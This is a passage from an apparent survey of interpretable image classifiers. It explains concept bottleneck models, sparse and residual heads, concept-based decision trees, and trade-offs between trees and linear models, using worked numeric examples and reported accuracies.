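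Corrections also improved the bird model, whose detectors were wrong on about 3.4% of attributes, or roughly four of the 112 for each photograph. These results are optimistic, however. The dataset's attribute labels are noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. Correcting a detector therefore means copying from the species' list, which comes close to revealing the species. A person correcting the detectors from a blurred photograph would do less well.

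The scale of the scores also affects interventions and accuracy. In the sequential and joint bird models, the head received raw scores with no fixed value for "present", so interventions set each score to its 95th percentile in the training data for "present" and its 5th for "absent". Feeding the head probabilities instead made interventions on the joint model more effective, but raised its error without interventions from 19.9% to 22.4%.

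### Adding concepts to a network that already exists

Training a bottleneck model in this way requires concept labels for every training image, which few collections have. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided this by leaving a trained network's feature extractor unchanged and replacing only the head. For each concept they trained a linear probe on 50 pairs of images with and without it, usually from a different collection. With h(x) for the image's features and v for the concept activation vector, the score is

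(h(x) · v) / (v · v)

They then trained a linear head to predict the true labels from these scores. When the features came from CLIP, they could also use the vector of a phrase such as "stripes", which required no example images. On the bird photographs, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed about 20 times as many concept annotations to reach similar accuracy.

One of their models uses eight concepts to separate malignant from benign skin lesions. The largest weights for "malignant" are on blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also treat as warning signs. The researchers caution that a concept's weight may not reflect its causal effect.

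The label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues needs no example images for other networks either, because it takes its concepts from GPT-3 and its training signal from CLIP. A concept list written by a language model needs filtering, since it can include the class name or a synonym. Without filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" in a model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". The researchers therefore deleted concepts that were too similar to a class name or to one another. When they asked GPT-3 for a second list, the ImageNet model was almost as accurate as before, at 71.89%. The concepts and weights in its explanations could be quite different, though, so neither list is the only correct account of the images.

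To explain a label, Oikarinen and colleagues first rescale each concept's scores to average zero across the training images. A concept that is less present than usual then has a negative score, which counts in favour of a class when multiplied by a negative weight. In one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most to the correct label, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also helped.

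They also changed a concept score for an ImageNet photograph of a strainer that the model had labelled "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. The score for "a hat" was 2.70. Setting it to zero, the average for the training images, changed the label to "strainer".

### How a sparse head drops concepts

Both post-hoc and label-free models keep their heads sparse with an elastic-net penalty. Apart from constant factors, they minimise

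label error + s × [α × (sum of |w|) + ½(1 − α) × (sum of w²)]

where w runs over the weights, s is the strength of the penalty and α divides it between two terms. Both groups set α to 0.99, so almost all of the penalty falls on the absolute values.

Absolute values produce exact zeros and squares do not. In a simplified case, suppose that a weight would be a without a penalty, and that moving it to w costs ½(w − a)². Adding s|w| moves the best value towards zero by s, and it stops at zero if it gets there. Adding ½sw² instead gives a/(1 + s), which is smaller than a but never zero. Here is the effect of the absolute-value penalty on six invented weights for the class "lemon":

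| Concept | No penalty | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| citrus fruit | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| yellow | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| oval | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a bowl | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| a leaf | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a kitchen | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concepts left | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In a real head the weights affect one another. If "yellow" and "the colour of butter" fire on the same images, the penalty may set either one's weight to zero and keep the other, so a zero weight doesn't show that a concept is irrelevant.

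Oikarinen and colleagues chose a sparsity constraint that left their ImageNet head with 34,550 of about 4.5 million weights. Removing the constraint raised accuracy from 71.95% to 74.09% on ImageNet and from 43.68% to 48.25% on Places365, a dataset of scenes. But in their example of a dense explanation, the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the score, and the rest came from the sum of more than 4,500 other features.

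Each of the 4,505 ImageNet concept scores is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 features. If these sums are varied enough, a dense head can combine them to reproduce any linear head on the original features, whatever the concepts are called. In that case, only the sparsity penalty forces the model to choose among the concepts.

### Accuracy compared with the original network

The following figures are from 2022 and 2023. Each row compares a concept model with the original network in the same paper:

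| Model | Images | Original network | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% |
| | Birds | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| | Birds | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| | Places365 | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| | ImageNet | 76.1% | 72.0% |

The post-hoc model did worst on CIFAR-100, where it had to separate 100 classes using 170 general-purpose concepts. With 527 concepts drawn from a knowledge graph and represented by CLIP's text vectors, it reached 60.0% accuracy.

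Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared a linear model on eight concepts with the original network on two collections of skin lesions. The chance that a malignant lesion gets a higher score than a benign one fell from 0.963 with the network to 0.947 with the linear model on the first collection, and from 0.821 to 0.736 on the second. They write that the linear model matched the network on both collections, but their results support this only for the first.

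Part of the accuracy loss in the label-free models comes from sparsity. On ImageNet, an ordinary final layer with equally few weights per class scored 74.35%, so sparsity accounts for roughly 1.8 points of the loss and the change to concepts for another 2.4. On Places365, a sparse final layer was about five points more accurate on concepts than on unnamed features.

More recent results are mixed. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of concept bottleneck model with a network trained only on labels. On the bird photographs, the label-only network was 91.9% accurate and a jointly trained model with soft concepts 70.8%. Penalizing how much information about the image the concept scores retain raised the soft joint model to 72.7%. The most accurate concept model reached 77.8%, but it represents each concept by vectors instead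 of a single score, so one can't explain its predictions with one weight per concept. The gaps were much smaller on two other collections. On AwA2, which contains photographs of animals, the label-only network was 89.3% accurate and the soft joint model 87.6%. On aPY, a collection of everyday objects and animals, the penalty raised the soft joint model from 79.7% to 86.0%, against 86.6% for the label-only network.

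The 21-point gap on birds is much larger than the 2.4 points Koh and colleagues lost with joint training on the same photographs in 2020, but it may not show a decline, because the networks and training methods differ. The unrestricted baselines in these four papers also range from 61.2% to 91.9%, and a stronger baseline is harder for the concepts to match.

Sparse heads remain in use. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) fit one head for broad classes such as "dog" and another for specific ones such as "border collie", both with the elastic-net penalty. They report higher accuracy than earlier sparse concept models. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also keeps a linear final layer, but feeds it image features rebuilt from a few concepts. In 2026, concept bottlenecks lower accuracy by under one point to more than ten, depending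 on the task and how well the chosen concepts cover it.

### What a residual branch adds and hides

When the concepts are not sufficient, a model can give the head a second source of information. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with a residual branch r, a linear model on the network's original features:

class scores = f(g(x)) + r(h(x))

They first fitted the concept part, froze it, and then fitted r to correct its errors. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100, close to the original model's 70.1%, and from 77.7% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10.

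A little algebra shows why this works so well. The concept scores are weighted sums of the features, which one can write as C h(x), and the head multiplies them by its weights W. If R holds the weights of the residual branch, the class scores, leaving out constants, are

W C h(x) + R h(x) = (W C + R) h(x)

This sum is a single linear head on the original features. Since R can be anything, the sum can equal any such head, including the one that the concept model replaced. The branch restores accuracy by letting the model use all the information that the bottleneck had excluded.

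The concept weights stay the same, but they alone no longer determine the label. Suppose a residual branch adds 5 to the score for "cardinal" in the bird example and nothing to the others. After the birdwatcher corrects the wings, "scarlet tanager" scores 5.2 and "cardinal" scores 1.0 + 5 = 6.0. The tanager has the higher score from the concepts, but the model still predicts "cardinal" because the residual branch adds 5 points that aren't tied to any named concept.

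Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the branch mostly changed labels that the concept part had predicted with low confidence, and that the changes corrected mistakes, which is reassuring about accuracy. But accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 16 points, so the branch must have changed the label of at least 16% of the images, and for each of these the concept part alone gives a different label from the full model. The branch can also add to the score of a label that it leaves unchanged.

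Interventions become less reliable for a similar reason. Koh and colleagues point out that a direct connection from the input may carry information about the same concept that a person is trying to correct. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing the connection, which restricts such models to the bottleneck, can greatly reduce their performance.

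### Changing the weights

Changing a weight in the head alters the model's behaviour on every input, whereas an intervention corrects only one input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether such weight changes can remove a misleading association. In one of their ten scenarios, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but none of the test photographs of tables did. The researchers set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero, without using any images from the test setting.

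This raised average accuracy over the ten scenarios from 65.6% to 68.6%. Scaling up the remaining positive weights to restore their original total raised it to 75.0%, a total gain about half as large as the gain from retraining the head on images from the new setting. Most of the gain came from the rescaling, so it may not show that the model stopped relying on dogs, because larger weights on the other concepts make the label "table" more likely wherever those concepts occur.

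In a second experiment, thirty volunteers who were machine learning practitioners or researchers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for a class and chose which to delete, without being told which association was misleading. They removed 3.65 concepts on average, in about 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%.

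If the residual branch also holds information about a deleted concept, deleting that concept should have less effect. The results partly support this. In the controlled scenarios, deleting and rescaling added 5.8 points with the branch and 9.3 without it. In the volunteers' scenarios, the gains were nearly equal, at 9.4 points with the branch and 9.9 without it. The models in the volunteers' scenarios used CLIP's text concepts, so the branch may have contributed less to their predictions.

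Oikarinen and colleagues used edits to repair single mistakes. Their ImageNet model labelled a hamper "shopping basket", although it had detected "made of rope or string", which is more typical of hampers. They raised that concept's weight for "hamper" and lowered it for "shopping basket" by the same amount:

change in weight = (score gap + margin) / (2 × concept score)

In an invented example with a gap of 1.2, a concept score of 3 and a margin of 0.6, each weight moves by 1.8/6 = 0.3, and "hamper" wins by 0.6. Five real edits of this kind, which changed ten weights in total, corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. All five edits were already known to help on those images, so the net gain of 21 correct predictions might be smaller on new images.

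## How can a tree be built in as the network's final stage?

A decision tree can be the replacement head instead of the linear models and small neural networks described so far. The simplest way is to train the concept detectors first and then fit an ordinary tree that predicts the true labels from their outputs.

Training the tree together with other parts of the network is harder. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the error. A small change to a yes-or-no test usually has no effect, but occasionally sends an image down a different branch. Many designs therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a probability for each branch.

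### Trees made from the final layer's weights

In *NBDT: Neural-Backed Decision Trees* (2020), Wan, Dunlap and colleagues turn a network's linear head into a tree. They merge the two classes with the most similar weights into a node, then keep merging the most similar pair of classes or nodes until a single root contains every class. Each node receives the average of the weights of the classes below it.

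To classify an image, the tree computes a score for each child of a node by multiplying the child's weights by the image's features. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^score for each child by the sum of e^score over all the node's children. The tree can then follow the most probable child at every node, or multiply the probabilities along the route to each class and choose the class with the highest product.

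The resulting tree doesn't always agree with the head it came from. Here is an invented head with three features:

| Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| car | 3 | 3 | −6 |

Cat and dog have the most similar weights, so they share a node with the average weights 2, 2 and 2. For an image with the features 1, 0 and 0, the original head gives "cat" a score of 4, "car" 3 and "dog" 0. At the root of the tree, the cat-and-dog node scores 2, the average of the "cat" and "dog" scores, while "car" scores 3. The probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, so the tree predicts "car". To avoid such errors, Wan and colleagues trained the network further with an added loss that falls as the route to the correct class becomes more probable.

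Their trees came within 1% of the original network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. On the full ImageNet, they reached 75.30% accuracy.

A neural-backed tree shows which groups of classes the model chose between, but its nodes don't test named concepts, so it is a limiting case of a concept-based tree. Wan and colleagues named the nodes afterwards with WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. A node above "cat" and "dog" might be named "animal", which describes the classes below the node and not the evidence for choosing it. In the invented example, the model moves from the root to the cat-and-dog node if 8 times feature 3 exceeds the sum of features 1 and 2. In a ResNet-50, the same kind of test would involve 2,048 unnamed features.

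### Nodes that weigh a few named concepts

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, build a similar hierarchy of classes but base each choice of branch on named concepts. They construct the model in five steps:

1. They average CLIP's vectors for the training images of each class and cluster these averages into a tree.
2. They remove nodes whose branches are too similar, which leaves a few broad nodes with many children each.
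3. A language model names the groups and lists visual concepts for each class, and the researchers filter the list much as Oikarinen and colleagues did.
4. At each node, a sparse linear model selects the concepts that best separate the classes.
5. They train the weights of all the nodes together and leave CLIP unchanged.

A node sees only its own concepts. It multiplies their CLIP scores by its weights to get one score per child, divides these scores by a learned number called the temperature, and applies the softmax function. A low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme. Each class has exactly one leaf, and its final score is

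class score = product of the branch probabilities on its path × b

where b is a learned correction for that class. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

The path can show where a prediction was uncertain. In one example, the model labelled a parking meter "reel". It assigned a probability of almost 100% to "objects and structures", then 69.24% to "everyday objects and apparel", and then 99.21% to "reel". The product is 68.69%, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the second step, where the other branch was "structures and vehicles".

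The concepts themselves are less helpful. The most active ones at that second step included "tactical utility belt" and "graduated fluid chamber", neither of which describes a parking meter. Correct predictions can also depend on odd concepts. For a photograph of a clean and jerk, a weightlifting move, "child-sized cleaning tool" was among the three most active concepts at the root. Wang and Paschke suspect the word "clean" in the class name is responsible.

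They compared their model with LaBo, a concept bottleneck model that uses a single linear layer, and gave both the same total number of concepts. The unrestricted model in this table is a linear head on all of CLIP's features:

| Images | Unrestricted | Single layer | Concept flow | Concepts per class, single layer | Concepts per class, concept flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.5% | 71.0% | 72.3% | 184 | 55 |
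| Human actions | 95.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 191 | 46 |
| Birds | 71.7% | 65.1% | 65.7% | 358 | 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 75.3% | 69.9% | 70.8% | 369 | 92 |
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 868 | 339 |

The hierarchy reduced the number of concepts per class by more than half without lowering accuracy, but 109 concepts for one bird are still too many to read. The bird model has only four internal nodes for 200 species, so the path has few steps, but each node is a large linear model that chooses among about 50 children on average.

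Another experiment by Wang and Paschke suggests that the tree itself reduces accuracy very little. When the nodes used CLIP's features directly, which makes the model roughly a neural-backed tree, it reached 72.1% on the birds, compared with 72.4% for a linear head in the same experiment. With concepts at the nodes, accuracy fell to 65.8%. On the human actions, the tree scored 93.7% without concepts and 85.4% with them. The loss therefore comes mainly from describing the image with a limited set of concepts.

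High accuracy doesn't show that the groups are sensible, either. With classes grouped at random, the model still reached 90.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.3% for CLIP-based groups. The difference was much larger on TinyImageNet, where random groups gave 60.4% and CLIP-based groups gave 71.2%.

Wang and Paschke also replaced the concepts with phrases made of random dictionary words. On CIFAR-10, a single linear layer reached 89.8% with 64 such phrases, while the hierarchy reached 76.0% because each node had too few phrases to separate its classes. They take this as evidence that the hierarchy limits leakage. But the protection depends on the number of concepts at each node. On ImageNet, where each node has many more concepts, the hierarchy reached 69.6% with random phrases, only about three points less than with real concepts.

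### One path or every leaf

In a tree with yes-or-no tests, only the tests on an image's decision path affect its label, whereas a tree with weighted routing sends a share of the image down every branch. According to Wang and Paschke, the tree that Rodríguez, Cuéllar and Morales (2024) placed on top of a concept bottleneck uses weighted routing. Each of its nodes receives all the concepts, and every leaf contributes to the prediction.

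Consider an invented tree of depth two that separates cars from people. Its root sends 0.6 of an image to the left and 0.4 to the right, and the nodes below divide these shares again. Each leaf holds a probability for both labels:

| Leaf | Share of the image | Car | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
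| 4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The probability of "car" is 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the tree predicts "person" with probability 0.55. The path with the largest share, 0.42, leads to a leaf that gives "car" a probability of 0.8, so an explanation that showed only this path would suggest "car" instead of "person". To account for the prediction, a reader has to combine all four leaves, or all 256 in a tree of depth eight.

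Concept flow models avoid this mixing because each class has only one leaf, but a reader may still have to compare paths. Suppose the root gives "animal" a probability of 0.55 and "vehicle" 0.45. If the animal node divides its share equally among cat, dog and horse, each gets about 0.18. If the vehicle node gives "car" a probability of 0.95, "car" gets 0.43 overall and wins, although "animal" had the higher probability at the root. The path to "car" explains its score, but the label also depends on how the animal node divides its share. Leaving aside the correction b, a path is enough to explain the label only when its probability exceeds one half, because no other class can then have a higher probability.

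### Hierarchies without branches

Two other hierarchical designs from 2026 don't route images. Xie and colleagues fit two sparse linear heads. The broad head uses 366 general concepts to choose among 61 groups of ImageNet classes, and the specific head uses a separate set of more detailed concepts to choose among all 1,000 classes. Each head can use every concept in its own set, and neither receives the other's output.

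The two labels can therefore contradict each other. Xie and colleagues reduce these conflicts with a loss that penalizes mismatched pairs, which raised agreement on ImageNet from 80.75% to 84.40%. In the remaining 16% of cases, the general explanation is for one group and the specific explanation is for a class outside it. On the bird images, the labels agree in 89.64% of cases.

The broad head identifies the correct group for only 81.50% of ImageNet photographs, whereas the class chosen by the specific head falls in the correct group for 87.77%. If the model had to choose a class within the broad head's group, its accuracy could not exceed 81.50%. The researchers restrict the specific head in this way only when a person has corrected the group.

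The specific head is 75.54% accurate on ImageNet and 75.35% on the birds, about 3.6 points and 1 point more than the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues. Having two levels does not by itself explain this gain, because ImageNet accuracy was 72.03% without the loss for conflicting labels and a second loss that makes both sets of concepts depend on the same regions of the image.

Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, start from a weakness of CLIP's concept scores. The scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" tend to rise and fall together, so a cat can score highly for "tail" when the photograph shows only its face. Their model merges related concepts into a small number of nodes, eight in the main experiments. Every node receives all the concepts and computes a Choquet integral, which extends a weighted average to pairs of concepts:

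node value = sum of a·u + sum over pairs of [b·min(u, u′) + c·max(u, u′)]

Here u and u′ are concept scores between 0 and 1, each concept has its own weight a, and each pair has its own weights b and c. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, and the maximum is high if at least one is.

For a node with two concepts, suppose "hair" scores 0.9 and "tail" 0.4. With invented weights of 0.3 for "hair", 0.2 for "tail", 0.3 for the minimum and 0.2 for the maximum, the node's value is

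0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.65

A concept's Shapley value, which measures its importance to the node, is its own weight plus half the weight of each pair that includes it. This gives 0.55 for "hair" and 0.45 for "tail". Kazmierczak and colleagues display these values as a word cloud for each node.

A second layer computes one Choquet integral per class from the node values, so every node can contribute to every class. Because none of the weights is negative, a higher concept score cannot lower any class's score. In the linear model with the wheel, eyebrow and fur, finding a wheel counted against "person", whereas here it can put "person" at a disadvantage only by raising another class's score more.

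On three tasks with three to six classes, CHOQOLATE ranked first or second in accuracy among the methods its developers compared. On the 200 bird species, it reached only 34.2%, while the best competitor, also limited to eight dimensions, reached 35.8%. The concept flow model reached 65.7% on the same collection with a smaller version of CLIP, so CHOQOLATE's accuracy was probably low because eight dimensions are too few to separate 200 species.

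### Tests on small weighted sums

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán use sparse oblique trees, in which an image again follows one path. Each node compares a weighted sum of a few features, rather than a single feature, with a threshold. The trees are called oblique because, on a plot of two features, a weighted sum gives a slanted boundary instead of one parallel to an axis.

Such tests are useful when several unreliable detectors are evidence for the same conclusion. For example, an animal might count as a bird if at least two of the detectors for "beak", "feathers" and "wings" fire. With hard concepts, an oblique tree can express this rule in one node, which tests whether beak + feathers + wings ≥ 2. An ordinary tree needs five nodes, because it has to check the remaining concepts separately for each result at the root. The oblique tree is smaller, but a reader must understand a sum at each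 node, and the sum has a clear meaning only if its features have names. An oblique tree on a network's unnamed features would have the same problem as a neural-backed tree.

### Trees that hand over difficult inputs

A small tree cannot always separate the classes accurately. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, let some of its leaves pass their inputs to a black box, meaning an accurate model that people can't readily interpret. The other leaves assign labels as usual. Their simplest method grows a standard CART tree and then decides for each leaf separately whether to defer. With λ as the price of handing over one input, a leaf defers if

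black box's errors + λ × inputs in the leaf < tree's errors

All three quantities are computed on the training data. The tree's errors are the inputs in the leaf that don't belong to the leaf's most common class. Dividing by the number of inputs simplifies the rule: a leaf defers if the black box would lower its error rate by more than λ.

Take an invented tree with three leaves and 100 training images:

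| Leaf | Images | Tree's errors | Black box's errors | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| B | 30 | 9 | 3 | 0.20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.30 |

At λ = 0.5 no leaf defers, and the model makes 21 errors. At λ = 0.25 only leaf C defers, so the tree labels 80% of the images itself (its coverage), and the errors fall to 15. At λ = 0.1 leaf B also defers, which reduces coverage to 50% and errors to 9. Deferring on every image would only reduce the errors to 8.

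The same trade-off appears in a collection of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not, where the black box alone was 94.7% accurate. On emails held back from training, the combined model was 93.6% accurate when the tree labelled 30.5% of them, 90.9% when it labelled 53.7% and 83.0% when it labelled 79.8%.

Considering the black box while growing the tree made little difference in tests by Schwartz and colleagues. They tried two ways of doing this, one of which searches for the best possible tree, and the average results over 15 tabular datasets were within 0.6 percentage points of the simple method's. They also proved a limit on the possible gain for tasks with two classes. If the black box is equally accurate everywhere and the fitted tree, with error rate R, is as good as any tree that never defers, the best deferring tree can improve on the simple method by at most R(1 − 2R). This is never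 more than 12.5 percentage points, and for R = 0.05 it is 4.5.

The limit no longer holds when the black box is good at some inputs and bad at others. In an artificial dataset, the black box was always right when a certain feature was present and guessed at random when it was absent. The feature was unrelated to the label, so testing it would not have made an ordinary tree more accurate. The two methods that took the black box into account could use the feature to decide when to defer to the black box, and they did better.

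Schwartz and colleagues tested the simple method for concept bottlenecks on the 200 bird species. Their tree uses the usual 112 attributes as hard concepts, and its depth of eight allows at least one leaf per species. The black box is an Inception v3 network with 22.2 million parameters that predicts the species directly from the pixels. When the tree labelled 57% of the photographs, the combined model matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with soft concepts, whose neural network head has about 60,000 parameters.

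For the photographs in that 57%, the path alone determines the label once the detectors have produced their outputs, so any two that follow the same path get the same species. This is an advantage over the residual branch described earlier, which can add unnamed evidence to every prediction. The path can still be wrong about the bird, because its tests rely on detectors that can make mistakes. The matching accuracy also doesn't show how accurate the tree is on these photographs. An overall accuracy of 80%, for example, could come from 75% on the tree's photographs and about 87% on the others.

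For the other 43%, the path shows only why the tree deferred. In one example, a photograph of a belted kingfisher goes through seven tests, which detect a grey back and a dagger-shaped bill among other things, and ends at a leaf that defers to the black box. The black box names the species correctly but gives no reasons in terms of concepts. A green kingfisher gets the same results on the first four tests but a different result on the test for a grey back, and the tree labels it.

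Deferral depends on which leaf a photograph reaches, not on how difficult the photograph is. A leaf defers if the black box did sufficiently better than the tree there in training, often because the concepts failed to separate similar species. If nearly all photographs of a species reach such leaves, that species almost never gets an explanation, even though the average coverage is 57%. Correcting a concept by hand can move a photograph to a leaf where the tree decides, but if the photograph still reaches a deferring leaf, its label stays the same because the Inception network uses only the pixels.

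## Is a tree or a linear model the better explanation?

An analyst can usually fit either a tree or a linear model to the outputs of a set of concept detectors. Trees tend to explain single decisions more briefly, and in two experiments people predicted a classifier's output more accurately from trees than from linear models. Linear models are better at combining many weak signs, and in the main comparison on factorised concepts, a linear model imitated the network more closely than a tree did.

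### Exceptions and sums

In the earlier example with wheels and eyebrows, the path "wheel absent, eyebrow present" leads to "person". This path expresses an exception, since an eyebrow indicates a person only if there is no wheel. If there is a wheel, no other evidence for a person can change the tree's label. In a linear model, the wheel only counts against "person", so enough evidence for a person can outweigh it. For the photograph of a driver, "car" scored 4 and "person" 2. If the model also had the concept "hand", with a weight of 3 for "person" and 0 for "car", a visible hand would raise "person" to 5 and change the label.

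Some rules are impossible for a linear model. Suppose a warehouse camera should flag a shoe box that contains exactly one shoe, using the hard concepts "left shoe" and "right shoe". This rule is an exclusive-or, meaning one or the other but not both. A linear model flags the box if b + w₁ × left + w₂ × right is above zero, so it would need

- neither shoe: b ≤ 0
- left shoe only: b + w₁ > 0
- right shoe only: b + w₂ > 0
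- both shoes: b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0, while adding the first and last gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both. A tree needs only three tests, one for the left shoe and then one on each branch for the right shoe. Minsky and Papert published this limit in 1969 for the perceptron, an early linear classifier. According to *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025), their result convinced many researchers to abandon neural networks for more than a decade.

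A linear model's limits depend on the list of concepts. If the list includes "pair of shoes" as well as "left shoe" and "right shoe", the score left + right − 2 × pair − 0.5 is positive only for a single shoe.

Trees, by contrast, have difficulty with sums, as the rule about beaks, feathers and wings showed, and the difficulty grows with the number of concepts. Suppose a skin lesion counts as suspicious if at least four of seven signs are present. A linear model gives each sign a weight of 1 and checks whether the total is at least 4. The smallest tree for this rule has 70 leaves, and each additional level doubles the maximum number of leaves a tree can have.

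### Questions that are easy for one and hard for the other

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares linear models with a family of diagrams that includes decision trees, by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a label. The classifiers it studies have yes-or-no inputs and two possible labels. For both linear models and these diagrams, a computer can quickly find the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse the label.

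It is harder to find the smallest set of concept values that guarantees the label, whatever the other concepts are. This is easy for a linear model. Take an invented model that predicts "cardinal" if

4 × crest + 2 × red body + 1 × long tail − 2.5 > 0

For a bird with all three properties, the crest alone guarantees the label, because the score would still be 1.5 without the other two. In general, one can add concepts in order of their influence until the rest cannot reverse the label. For the tree-like diagrams, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

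A decision path guarantees its label, but it may include unnecessary tests. Suppose a tree labels a bird "water bird" if it has webbed feet, and otherwise tests for a flat bill and gives the same label if it finds one. The path for a bird with a flat bill and no webbed feet lists both facts, although the bill alone guarantees the label. A reader might conclude that the absence of webbed feet is evidence for "water bird". *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that even optimal trees can have such paths, and reports that a path can contain many more unnecessary tests than necessary ones.

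Trees are better than linear models when someone knows only some of the concepts and wants to count how many combinations of the others would give a certain label. In a tree, they can add up the combinations that reach each leaf with that label. For linear models, this count is believed to be even harder to compute than solving an NP-complete problem.

These differences matter mainly for long lists of concepts, because with ten hard concepts a computer can check every combination. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of how well people understand a model.

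### When the data change

As the example with the faulty wheel detector showed, a small change in the data can change the test at the root of a tree, and so every path below it. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) notes that the different trees perform equally well if the training sample is large enough. But equally accurate trees can give different reasons for the same label. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes this problem in health care, where a tree may change notably when analysts retrain it on more patients' records.

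Linear models can mislead when the true relationship is not linear. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a simulation in which a yes-or-no outcome depended only on a person's age and body mass index. Once the relationship was moderately nonlinear, a linear model with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights also used irrelevant features, so its weights no longer showed what the outcome depended on. The experiment compared this model with a boosted model, which adds up many trees, so the experiment does not show that a single small tree would have done better.

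### Running a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could work out a model's answer themselves. They drew each tree as a flow chart and presented each logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, as a worksheet of multiplications and additions. The models used two to five made-up numerical inputs, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants first worked out the answer for one set of inputs, then had to give the answer for a slightly changed set without filling in the worksheet again.

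Among the 930 participants whose answers counted, these were the shares of correct answers:

| Task | Tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77.1% | 63.7% |
| Changed input | 77.3% | 62.3% |
| Both correct | 63.9% | 45.7% |

Guessing would give 50% on each of the first two tasks. The advantage of trees partly reflects the arithmetic that linear models require. This arithmetic is simpler for hard concepts because one only has to add the weights of those present. With trees, participants made more mistakes as the number of operations grew, so the result may not extend to large trees.

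### A tree and a linear model for the same network

ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, explains a network by a linear model on factorised concepts. Its weights come directly from the network. A ResNet-50 averages each feature over all positions in the image and applies a linear head to the averages. If the activations are S·P + U, where U is what the factorisation leaves out, the score for a class is

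score = average(S) · P · w + average(U) · w + b

where w holds the head's weights for that class. The concept weights are therefore P · w. If a concept's direction has the values 0.5, 2 and 0 on three features, and the head gives these features weights of 1, 0.4 and −0.3, the concept's weight is 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.4 + 0 × (−0.3) = 1.3. This weight is the same for every image. The explanation omits the term with U, so its label can differ from the network's only when that term affects which class wins.

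In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, Mutahar and Miller kept these concepts but replaced the linear model with a decision tree fitted to the network's labels. They called the method TreeICE. They tested both methods on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species, using groups of 4 to 14 species and 5 to 30 concepts. For each setting they tried ten groups of species, with trees up to ten levels deep. These are the averages:

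| Model | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TreeICE's tree | 78.71% | 78.67% |
| ICE's linear model | 88.93% | 88.50% |
| Original network | – | 97.75% |

To measure accuracy, they refitted the tree, this time to the true labels. Such a tree can replace the head, but it would lower accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

With only five concepts, the linear model's fidelity fell to 20% or less in the worst settings, while the tree's stayed above 50%. This is probably because the tree could adapt to the few concepts available, whereas the original head fixed the linear model's weights. A linear model fitted to the network's labels might have avoided this drop, but Mutahar and Miller did not include one. The low values also reduce the linear model's average, so its lead with ten or more concepts was probably greater than ten points.

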